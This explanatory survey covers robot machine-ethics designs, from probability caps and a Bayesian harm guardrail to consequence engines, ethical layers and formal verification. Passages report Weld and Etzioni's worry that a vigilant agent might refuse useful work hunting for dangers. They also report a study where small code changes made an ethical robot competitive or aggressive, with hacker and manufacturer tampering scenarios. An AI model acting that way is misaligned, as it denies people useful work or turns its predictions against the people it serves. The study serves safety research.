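Over 100,000 deliveries, driving fast would injure about ten people. Driving slowly would have the 9.5% chance of at least one injury calculated above and add 400,000 minutes of delay compared with driving fast. Staying put would injure nobody but add 2.8 million minutes.

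The expected-cost rule depends on how much delay the designer considers as bad as one injury. If that figure is above about 40,400 minutes, or four weeks, the robot drives slowly. Many designers would be reluctant to choose a figure, and it becomes harder to defend as the robot has to trade off more kinds of harm. But anyone who lets the robot drive fast has implicitly accepted a figure below four weeks.

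A cap on the probability of harm spares the designer from assigning harm a numerical value, but it ignores severity. A cap of 1 in 100,000, for example, would allow an action with a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing someone but forbid one with a 1 in 50,000 chance of bruising someone. The designer could set a separate cap for each level of severity, but would then have to make some of the judgments that a single cap was meant to avoid.

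The cap also needs a specified period. If the designer applies it to each movement rather than each delivery, the robot can split the fast trip into 20 movements with a risk of 1 in 200,000 each. Every movement meets the cap, although the risk of the whole trip is ten times the limit. Applying the cap to a year's work would prevent this, but the robot would then have to track the risk it had already taken that year.

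In a crowded corridor, every route might exceed the cap. A relative cap could instead permit any route with at most twice the risk of the safest one. This always leaves the robot at least one permitted route, but the permitted routes may all be dangerous. If staying put counts as an option with no risk, the relative cap is also zero, and the robot may not take any route that carries risk.

The ban looks best if the hospital counts only injuries that the robot causes. But if a patient might die without the medicine, staying put also carries a risk, and a ban covering both clauses of the First Law would forbid all three options.

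Limits on probability are also useful when a machine learns from data. The Michael Dukakis Institute reported on a framework from the University of Massachusetts and Stanford for "Seldonian" algorithms, named after Asimov's character Hari Seldon. A user can tell such an algorithm to improve the controller of an insulin pump without making dangerously low blood sugar more frequent. The algorithm handles this constraint with probabilities rather than requiring certainty. The baseline is how often low blood sugar happens now. A rule that the pump must never cause low blood sugar would probably forbid insulin altogether.

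### Judging a choice by how it might look afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection as a different way to make decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines each major foreseeable outcome of an action and asks whether the choice would still seem justified looking back from it. Kolker and colleagues turned this into a procedure for machines in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). They wanted to improve on the usual approach in machine ethics, which judges one action by one moral theory and often leaves out probability.

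The program generates an argument for each action from the viewpoint of each of its possible outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) explains that another argument defeats this one if a different action could foreseeably have avoided a moral violation. The original action then has negative retrospection on that outcome, meaning that the decision would look like a mistake in hindsight. The program chooses an action with no negative retrospection on any outcome or, if there isn't one, the action with the lowest probability of negative retrospection.

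In a simplified version of the hospital case, the only moral principle is that the robot must not injure anyone. An injury during a fast or slow delivery would lead to negative retrospection, because staying put would have avoided it. Staying put never leads to negative retrospection, so the robot stays put, as it would under the ban.

If another principle requires medicine to arrive within ten minutes, staying put is certain to break it, and driving would have avoided that. Every option now has some probability of negative retrospection: 1 in 10,000 for driving fast, 1 in 1,000,000 for driving slowly and 1 for staying put. The robot drives slowly because that option has the lowest probability. The cap led to the same choice, but it required someone to set a limit.

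But with these numbers, the procedure gives a late delivery the same weight as a broken hip. The robot would stay put if driving slowly had a 1% chance of injuring someone and staying put had a 0.9% chance of a late delivery, but it would drive if the two chances were reversed. The full procedure is less limited, because its arguments appeal to different values and can draw on several moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* calls its way of combining those theories fairly simple. The procedure also considers only how each course of events ends, while Hansson's original allows judgments from points along the way.

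### Where the probability comes from

All these methods except the outright ban on an action require a probability of harm. For a small model with known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can calculate this probability exactly, as researchers have done for a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. A robot in a hospital corridor has to estimate it, and its model of the corridor may be wrong.

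Suppose there are two theories about the hospital robot's sensors. In the first, the sensors detect everyone, and a slow delivery has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring someone. In the second, they miss people in dark clothing, and the chance is 1 in 1,000. The robot's data so far make the first theory 99.5% likely and the second 0.5% likely. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 6 in 1,000,000, which is below the cap of 10 in 1,000,000. But if the second theory is true, the risk on every trip is 100 times the cap.

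Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious estimate for this situation. They use a theory that is still plausible given the data and predicts a high probability of harm to derive an upper bound on the risk under the true theory. A guardrail would calculate this bound before each action and block the action if the bound is too high. In the hospital, if the guardrail counts a 0.5% theory as plausible, the bound is 1 in 1,000 and the robot may not drive.

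The bound is useful only if the method considers the true theory. If the real danger were to people in wheelchairs and no theory mentioned them, the robot could pass every check and still hit them. Bengio and colleagues present the work as theory and list open problems that must be solved before it can become a practical guardrail.

A cautious guardrail can also prevent the robot from collecting the evidence that would clear it to drive. Each delivery without an injury makes the theory about dark clothing slightly less likely. If the guardrail excludes theories with a probability below 0.01%, the robot would need about 3,900 safe deliveries before it could drive under the cap. But if the theory were true, that many deliveries would injure about four people. The hospital would do better to test the sensors on dummies in dark coats.

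## Preventing harm through inaction: robots that predict what will happen to people

Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a person from harming herself. Computers in 1994 already had a primitive form of vigilance, in messages asking a user to confirm that she wanted to delete all her files. Such a message is easy to build because the computer carries out the deletion and can wait for an answer first. A robot near someone walking towards a hole has to predict where she will go and find a way to prevent her fall in time.

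### Vigilance as an extra argument

Weld and Etzioni suggested adding an argument to dont-disturb and restore that names whose actions the constraint covers. The backup constraint then becomes:

dont-disturb(self, on-tape(f) ∨ file(f))

If the user replaces "self" with "Sam", the agent must try to stop Sam from deleting files that have no backup. Under restore(Sam, compressed(f)), it recompresses the files that Sam leaves uncompressed. With "everyone", it watches all other agents and cleans up after them.

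This small change in notation makes the constraint much harder to satisfy. Doing nothing always satisfies an ordinary dont-disturb constraint, but an agent that does nothing while Sam deletes his thesis violates the extended one. The planner also can't guarantee success, since Sam may delete the file whatever the agent does, so the constraint can only require the agent to try to stop him. Because the new argument always names an agent, the constraint doesn't cover harm that nobody causes, such as a disk failure or a falling branch, although Asimov's inaction clause does.

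Weld and Etzioni raised three objections to their own suggestion. One is that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it may work against them. For example, Sam may uncompress a file to edit it, and a tidy agent would compress it again while he is still working. To avoid this, the agent needs some way to tell when Sam has finished.

They also expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. Finally, an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. This follows quite directly from how Asimov ranked his laws, because somebody nearby could always be about to fall, and preventing that takes priority over obeying an order to deliver medicine.

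### The consequence engine

Twenty years later, researchers in Bristol and Berlin built a small robot that could do part of this. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes its consequence engine, which starts from the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to them all and scores the danger of each predicted outcome. A separate set of rules compares the scores and determines which actions the robot's controller favors. The engine runs alongside the controller, so the robot can still move without it.

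Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a robot and a person who are both near a hole. An outcome scores 0 if it is safe, 4 if it is a low-speed collision and 10 if it is a fall into the hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
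| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person.

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They aren't equal, so the second branch applies, and the robot goes right and bumps into her. Its own score is then 4, although it could have been 0. If she were going to fall whatever the robot did, all her scores would be 10, and the first branch would keep the robot from sacrificing itself without helping her.

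Winfield and colleagues say that this matches the First Law remarkably well, because the robot normally avoids hitting people but will do so to prevent something worse. Asimov's wording doesn't cover conflicts between the two clauses. The rule resolves them by treating harm the robot causes the same as harm it allows. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues would forbid the collision, because the robot would not have hit the person if it had stayed still.

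The rule can also allow the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the person is standing safely to the robot's right. Turning right would hit her, for a score of 4, and the other three actions leave her at 0. Because her scores aren't equal, the second branch applies and allows all three actions that leave her at 0, including driving straight ahead into the hole. The formal version that Dennis and colleagues later built avoids this by choosing the actions that are best for people and then, among those, the ones that are best for the robot.

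Each simulation gives a single outcome, so the rule doesn't account for how likely the fall is. If the person has a probability p of falling, her expected score is 10p if the robot leaves her alone and 4 if it bumps into her. The collision is worthwhile only if p is above 40%. Most people who can see a hole will walk around it, so a robot that assumed everyone kept walking in a straight line would needlessly knock many of them over.

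### The weighted sum on the real robots

The robots in the experiments had too many possible actions to score by hand, so Winfield and colleagues used functions that give every point on the floor a value instead of the if-then rule. One function draws the robot towards its goal. A stronger one draws it towards anyone the simulation shows to be in danger, and has no effect when nobody is. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, each action's score is a weighted sum of its closeness to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to others and its closeness to them. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

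A weighted sum puts people's safety first only if harm to a person outweighs any possible progress towards the goal. If progress can add at most 1 and a person's fall subtracts 10, no amount of progress can make up for the fall. If the fall subtracts only 0.5, the robot will sometimes carry on to its goal while the person falls. According to Dennis and colleagues, the original robots' weights were set so that danger to a person was enough to rule out an action.

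### The e-puck experiments

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. They called the robot with the engine A, after Asimov. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the human. H drove straight ahead and used infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, but it couldn't detect the hole. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm.

A's engine ran twice a second on a laptop linked to the robot by WiFi. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each half-second. That was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions, and the researchers chose 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal. Looking 30 seconds ahead would have limited the engine to comparing about ten actions.

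In the first trial A was alone, with the hole between it and its goal, and it avoided the hole every time. In the second trial H headed for the hole. When the simulation showed that H would fall in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. A saved H in every run, although Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs there were.

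The third trial added another stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield, in his own account of the experiment, gives the counts:

| Stand-ins saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The 14 complete failures are surprising because A had enough time to save one of the two stand-ins. Winfield saw in the videos that A would start towards one, switch to the other almost immediately, and lose so much time that it reached neither. The two were in equal danger, so the engine had no basis for ranking one above the other. Most of the successes happened because small random differences in the robots' starting positions and times made the engine detect one danger first.

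The engine also kept no memory from one cycle to the next. This made its predictions more reliable, because each new simulation started from current positions and the errors shrank as A approached H. But it also meant that A could abandon a rescue it had already started.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom a robot saves. A reader of Winfield's account pointed out that Asimov had dealt with this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. A random choice favours nobody, so it seems fairly safe for an engineer to add. It would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs.

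These experiments show that a robot can run such predictions fast enough to act on them, but they don't test any of Weld and Etzioni's three objections. H couldn't be annoyed and had no purpose that A could interfere with. A didn't have to search for danger, because the researchers had programmed the hole's location into its simulator and an overhead tracking system reported where H was. If someone had moved the hole, A would not have detected the change.

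### An ethical layer on humanoid robots

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built a second version on small humanoid NAO robots. They put the predictions and the scoring in an "ethical layer" that checks the controller's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives reasons for keeping the layer separate. Engineers can test it independently of the rest of the robot, fit the same design to different robots, and use its records to explain a decision after something goes wrong.

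The arena held two small tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The layer predicts which table H is heading for based on which one H's gaze is closer to. It then evaluates up to five destinations for its own robot: the two tables and three points along H's expected path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts this with the e-puck version, which evaluated every point on its grid.

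For each destination, the layer simulates both robots walking in straight lines and assumes that they will stop if they come within 50 cm of each other. It then works out how safe H would be from its final distance d, in metres, to the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. The robot's own safety uses the same formula. If H's safety is 0.75 or lower, meaning H would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, that number becomes the action's score, and orders and the robot's own safety don't count. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's safety and on whether the action obeys an order, with obedience counting for more. The layer imposes the best action only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise doesn't keep the robot switching between actions.

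Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to test whether the robot followed Asimov's order of priority:

| What H does | H's spoken order | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | None | Its default goal is the dangerous table, but it goes to the safe one |
| Stands still | "Go to the dangerous table" | Obeys |
| Walks to the dangerous table | None | Blocks H's path, then goes to its own goal |
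| Walks to the dangerous table | "Go to the safe table" | Blocks H's path first, then obeys |

The robot ran the same code in all four experiments and behaved as intended in each. The published plots show five runs per experiment. In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than H did, so it put H's safety above its own.

But the scoring doesn't guarantee this priority. Suppose no one has given an order, and one action would leave H 30 cm from the danger, for a score of 0.62. A second action would keep H completely safe but leave the robot 20 cm from the danger, for a score of 0.38. The robot would take the first action, although it leaves H in danger by the layer's own standard. This didn't matter in the experiments, because H was walking right up to the dangerous table, where its score would have been only about 0.08.

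The robot's task was also easier than it would be with a person. The robot could walk at 8 cm per second, while H could walk at only 3 cm per second. The layer assumed that H would stop 50 cm away, which was true because the researchers had programmed H to do so, but a person might step around the robot and keep going.

Vanderelst and Winfield knew that modelling the human was the hardest part. In the 2016 version, they imagine a woman running down a corridor to deliver a package to a room whose door is dangerous to open. A robot that predicts only her next few steps will not detect the danger until she reaches for the handle, but one that infers her destination can warn her earlier. They call a general model of human behaviour a daunting challenge, but think a robot could manage with a narrow one, such as a model of factory workers or other drivers.

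Such a model would help with Weld and Etzioni's first objection, since it includes people's goals, but the robot would still need a rule for when to respect those goals. If a firefighter walks towards the dangerous table on purpose, the layer will make the robot step in front of her, as it did with H.

### How ethical is such a robot?

Winfield's own short answer to this question, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), was "not very". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that the robot was ethical in a limited sense. It considers the consequences of its actions, to which most moral theories give some weight, but this doesn't mean it can choose the right action all things considered.

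Winfield then placed the robot on a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level includes any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as a knife. The next is for machines designed to avoid doing harm, such as a blunt plastic knife or a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it. The third is for explicit ethical agents, which can reason about ethics, and the highest is for full ethical agents, which can also make moral judgments and justify them.

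Winfield put his robot in the explicit group because it compares the predicted consequences of its actions using ethical rules. He called it an "ethical zombie" and said it was far from a full ethical agent, since it has to follow the rules in its code and can't justify what it did.

His claim that the engine reasons about ethics seems too strong. The engine predicts and compares outcomes, but the researchers had already assigned a value of 4 to a collision and 10 to a fall, and decided that people come before robots. A chess program also compares the results of its moves, but few people would say it reasons about whether winning is good.

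### The same layer can do harm

Vanderelst and Winfield later became much more cautious about their own design. Their 2018 paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, adapted the ethical layer to a guessing game between two NAO robots, one of which again stood in for a human. One of two places on the floor brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the robot with the ethical layer had been told which was which. When the stand-in headed for the wrong place, that robot waved its arms to point out the right one.

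They then made two more versions of the robot, each with a very small change to the code that ranks outcomes. One was competitive and went for the reward itself, whatever H wanted. The other was aggressive and directed H to the penalty, although it gained nothing by doing so. The code that predicted H's behaviour was the same in all three versions.

The demonstration had only three runs of each case, but the argument doesn't depend much on the number of runs. A robot that can predict which action will help someone can also predict which will hurt her. This matters more for the inaction clause than for the injury clause. A planner with dont-disturb constraints doesn't need a model of what people want or how they respond to advice, so an attacker who corrupts its constraints has less to exploit.

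Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways in which this could happen outside a laboratory:

- A manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour for profit.
- A user or a support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose.
- A hacker could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars.

They consider hacking the most serious risk. Any car can be hacked, but they argue that a car with explicit ethical rules is easier to turn into a weapon, because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

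They suggest leaving out adjustable settings, encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them against a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would run without its ethical rules, so it would stop rescuing people but could still avoid bumping into them. They doubt that any of this would stop the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys. They conclude that the risk makes it seriously doubtful whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all.

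That conclusion is probably too broad. Leaving the layer out allows harm that it would have prevented, and Vanderelst and Winfield don't weigh that harm against the risk of including the layer. But their result does mean that testing the layer before the robot leaves the factory isn't enough. Somebody also has to make sure that the robot is still running the code that passed the test.

### Newer predictions and robots around people

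*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), which looks back on this work, still describes the robot as saving another robot that acts as a proxy human. Since then, large models trained on text, images and video have made much richer predictions possible. The e-puck's engine could predict only a fall into a hole that somebody had described to it. A model that watches video can recognize a pan about to boil over or a child reaching for a socket without a separate simulation of each.

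Judging when to intervene is still difficult. Jindal and colleagues tested models on the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, without having a robot act on the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment for preventing the injury within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of cases. An early answer is much better than a late one, because a robot that waits until after the last moment can't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose earlier moments than GPT-5. The smaller, faster models, which suit a robot's onboard computer, generally did worse on the benchmark than the larger ones.

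Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that watches continuous video and plans a robot's steps while a separate model controls its movements. On a test of finding the moment an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the planning model was 91.3% accurate and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. They also report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted the work only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that such stopping is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

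Stopping near people serves the injury clause, and on Moor's scale it belongs with the blunt knife. But it can also work against the inaction clause. If a child runs up to the stove and reaches for a hot pan, a cooking robot that can only stop will stand next to her while she burns her hand.

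## Checking by proof that a robot picks the least harmful action

The e-puck with the consequence engine saved a single stand-in in every run, but those runs can't show what a robot would do in a situation that nobody staged. A model checker can search every situation in a finite model. However, if a programmer writes the model by hand, it may differ from the program on the robot, and the proof may not apply to that program.

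### Checking the program itself

Java Pathfinder (JPF) avoids the separate model by running the actual program. Java programs run on a virtual machine, a program that carries out their instructions one by one. JPF uses a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in the run. When more than one thing could happen next, such as a sensor detecting something or not, JPF follows one possibility as far as it goes, then goes back and follows the next.

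Agent JPF (AJPF) is a version of JPF for programs in BDI languages, which describe an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is just an entry in the program's database about the agent or its surroundings, and it may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is now pursuing. AJPF adds operators for these to linear temporal logic. For example, B(p) means p is among the agent's beliefs.

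Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* gives the example of a vehicle with two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The checker gives the agent all four combinations of these beliefs and examines each decision, without needing to simulate a road or a camera. This proves that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.

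This proof doesn't cover whether an obstacle is really there or whether the brakes work. The researchers deliberately accepted this limit because nobody can write down everything that might happen on a street. Fisher (2015) describes the method as verifying what a system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. To conclude that the vehicle never hits anything, an engineer also needs evidence from other methods, such as testing, that the sensors detect every obstacle in time and that the vehicle stops when the agent commands it to.

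### An aircraft that ranks its concerns

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft. They ranked four general concerns from most to least serious: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself, and damage to property. For each phase of flight, a designer turns these concerns into concrete outcomes and ranks each one, with higher numbers for worse violations.

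*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a later version, which defines a principle as something that the agent considers it unethical to "allow or cause" to fail. This wording covers both clauses of the First Law, but the examples are all about damage that the aircraft's own movements might do.

The aircraft usually acts on ordinary plans without reasoning about ethics. These plans follow the Rules of the Air, and Dennis and colleagues assume they are ethical. If no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, it gets alternatives from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it might violate. In the prototype, the researchers wrote these alternatives by hand for each scenario.

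To compare two plans, the agent sets aside the violations they share and looks at the worst one left on each side. The plan with the less serious one is better. If they are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations at that rank is better. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
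| Field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it has the only violation of rank 5. The power lines and the road share the violations of ranks 4 and 2. Those are the road's only violations, but the power lines have two more, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The agent ignores how likely a violation is and how bad it would be. A field with one person at the far edge gets the same label as a field with a crowd in the middle. One violation of rank 5 also outweighs any number of violations of rank 4, so the aircraft would risk any amount of infrastructure to avoid a remote chance of hitting someone.

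In the scenario that Dennis and colleagues verified, an intruder aircraft approaches head on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three alternatives. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule, which has rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which has rank 4. An emergency landing risks the same collision and also violates concerns of ranks 2 and 3. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches the turn, the agent returns to base.

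In the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan might succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the agent's chosen plan violates that concern, then every plan it hasn't yet tried violates the same concern or one at least as serious. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These four properties don't quite establish that the agent picks the best plan. They would still hold if it chose the emergency landing over returning to base, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, the most serious concern. Yet the landing has two extra violations. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can close such gaps. In other checks, AJPF covered every combination of violated concerns and verified that the agent always chose the least unethical plan. With fixed landing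 sites, it also verified that the aircraft used a public road only when no empty field was available.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) qualify their result by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to notice people in a field and does not label the plan accordingly, the aircraft may land on them without violating any verified property.

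The ranks can be wrong too. In another scenario, the uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft crossing ahead. It turns left because a collision with airport equipment has rank 2, while one with a person has rank 3 and one with a crewed aircraft has rank 4. Damage to the uncrewed aircraft itself has rank 1.

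The program listing in the 2013 paper has these ranks in reverse, probably by mistake. An agent with the reversed ranks would continue straight into the crewed aircraft. A proof that it always picks the least unethical plan would still succeed, because the proof takes the ranking as given.

### A formal version of the consequence engine

The aircraft's planner labels each plan with its violations, whereas the e-puck's engine predicts them by simulation. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt that engine so that AJPF could check it. They needed a new version because AJPF checks Java, and the original was a Python program closely tied to the rest of the robot's control code. The whole prototype took them less than a week.

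The new engine has an order of precedence, with people ahead of the robot, and a severity score for each outcome. It filters the simulated actions for one kind of actor at a time. Let A be the set of actions still available and h the actor. Let O(a, h) be the outcomes predicted for h if the robot takes action a, and let f(o) be the severity of outcome o. The engine keeps:

{a ∈ A : Σ<sub>o ∈ O(a, h)</sub> f(o) ≤ Σ<sub>o ∈ O(a′, h)</sub> f(o) for every a′ ∈ A}

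It adds up the severities for that actor and keeps the actions with the lowest total. It does this for people, then repeats it for the robot using only the actions that are left. From the final set, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal.

In the earlier case, a person stands safely to the robot's right and there is a hole straight ahead. The filter for people removes turning right, and the filter for the robot then removes driving ahead. The robot uses its goal only to choose between turning left and standing still, so no amount of progress toward the goal can make up for harm to a person.

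Dennis and colleagues add up severity scores partly to minimize the number of people harmed, but the result depends on how the simulator counts outcomes. Their simulator reports outcomes for "human" as a type, without distinguishing individuals. If it lists each outcome only once, then with the e-puck's score of 10 for a fall, an action that lets two people fall scores 10, the same as an action that lets one fall.

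Counting each person separately fixes this, and two falls now score 20. But three collisions score 12, more than the 10 for one fall, so the robot would let somebody fall into the hole rather than bump into three people. Raising the score for a fall to 100 has the same result once there are 26 collisions. A designer who thinks that no number of bumps justifies a fall could have the engine minimize falls first and count collisions only to break ties.

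### Two people on a grid

AJPF needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the e-puck's arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because that is false. In several situations, the hole lies between the robot and a person about to fall in, so the robot can't go straight to her without falling in itself.

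Dennis and colleagues therefore tried to prove something weaker, which excuses the robot when it has no safe path. For H1, they give the property as:

□(B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen)

Here "danger" means that H1 is in danger, "path" means that the robot has a safe path to H1, and "fallen" means that H1 has fallen into the hole. They proved this for H1 and the equivalent for H2.

The position of the first □ matters. As printed, it covers only the condition, so the formula applies only to runs in which the robot believes at every moment that H1 is in danger and that it has a path. At the start, nobody has moved yet and the robot can't tell that anyone is in danger. No run meets the condition, and the formula would be true whatever the robot did. Dennis's later explanation gives a more useful reading: if the robot can always find a safe path to a person when it believes she is in danger,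 she doesn't fall. That would be:

□(B(danger) → B(path)) → □¬B(fallen)

Even this version of the property can hold when a person falls. Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that H1 never falls but H2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. The property still holds because the robot has no safe path to H2 in the runs where H2 falls.

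The robot has no path because of its own first move. Its goal is too far to reach in one move, so it first goes to a far corner, the closest square to the goal that it can safely reach. From there, the hole lies between it and H2. The engine allows the move to the corner because nobody appears to be in danger at that moment and every safe square is equally good for people. If the robot chose at random among squares equally close to its goal, the probabilities would be different.

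So the robot satisfies a property meant to capture the inaction clause by putting itself where it can't help. A stronger property would require it to keep a path open to anyone who might soon be in danger. The model checker did at least expose this fault, which would be harder to spot in a few trial runs. The 72% is not an estimate for real robots, because the e-pucks couldn't cross their arena in one step and the stand-ins for humans drove steadily towards the hole instead of moving at random.

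### The engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without any surroundings, so that the result wouldn't depend on one grid. They gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations for each action and 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored them all.

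It proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will make a person fall only if it predicts a fall for every other action too. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action leads to a fall for the robot or to a fall or collision for the person. The engine therefore follows the intended priorities, at least when each outcome can occur only once per action. If three people could each have a separate collision, the first property would fail because of the summing problem.

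Dennis and colleagues called the work "only preliminary", and they were open about its limits:

- The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't avoid an action that will later leave it with nothing but bad options.
- It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context.
- Someone else has to decide the priorities, and the engine can't work them out from more basic principles.
- People's outcomes always come before the robot's, so the robot can't move slightly too close to someone to escape its own destruction.

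The engine is also only as good as its simulator. Later projects dealt with some of these limits better than others.

### Checking the code on a real robot

The 2015 proofs covered a rewritten engine in an invented world. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), verified the decision-making code of a working robot. They wrote a Python library for BDI programs and used it for the part of the robot's ethical layer that chooses between tasks. They also built a translator that turns that part into a model for AJPF, so a programmer doesn't have to write a second version by hand.

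Bremner and colleagues also replaced the numerical score of the earlier NAO robots with a series of comparisons. The layer first compares two tasks by how far each leaves the human from danger. If they tie, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how safe they are for the robot. This sequence follows Asimov's laws, although Bremner and colleagues chose the laws only as a familiar test case and don't recommend them.

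Each comparison has a threshold. Two tasks that both leave the human at a safe distance count as equal, however much the distances differ. A task that leaves the human too close to danger always ranks below one that doesn't. The new comparisons prevent the robot from leaving the human in danger to keep itself safe, which the old score allowed. They also slightly relax the strict priority of people over robots, because a small loss of distance for someone who is still safe no longer outweighs everything else.

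In trials with two NAO robots, one of them again standing in for a human, the other protected itself, obeyed orders and prevented harm in the intended order of priority. Its predictions weren't very accurate, and in the rescue trials, errors in the simulated walking times made the robot approach the stand-in from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The rescue still worked because the layer made a new prediction about once a second.

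Bremner and colleagues then added a rule that, when the human is still far from danger and the laws don't settle the choice, the robot should prefer the meeting point where it will wait longest. This gave the robot enough margin for error to reach the stand-in's path in time and meet it there. The model checker did not contribute to this improvement, since the proofs cover only how the robot ranks its predictions.

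They proved three properties, one for each law. For the First Law, if the robot selects task 1, then task 1 either keeps the human out of significant danger or leaves her in less danger than task 2 would. For the Second, if the robot selects task 1 even though task 2 would carry out the order better, then task 2 would put the human in more danger. The Third has the same form, with the robot's own safety ranked below the other two laws.

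| Tasks compared | States explored | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The result for three tasks needed extra assumptions. At first, the checker supplied every combination of comparisons, including impossible ones in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. Bremner and colleagues stopped that check after a week.

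The impossible combinations also caused a fourth property to fail, that the robot eventually selects some task. When the comparisons form a cycle, no task is best and the robot selects none. This property is needed because a robot that never selects a task satisfies the other three, which all begin with "if the robot selects task 1".

They then told the checker to ignore circular comparisons, and it proved all four properties. The assumption seems safe because the comparisons come from distances and times, which can't produce a circular ordering. Bremner and colleagues also point to a method that checks such assumptions while the robot is running, so a monitor can detect when the surroundings break one and the proof no longer applies.

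The proof covers three tasks, but in the rescue trials the layer chose among five: the two objects in the arena and three meeting points. Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough, because the planner adds three when the human is in danger. The properties probably hold for five as well, since the code compares tasks two at a time, but the model checker didn't establish this. Going from two tasks to three had already multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400.

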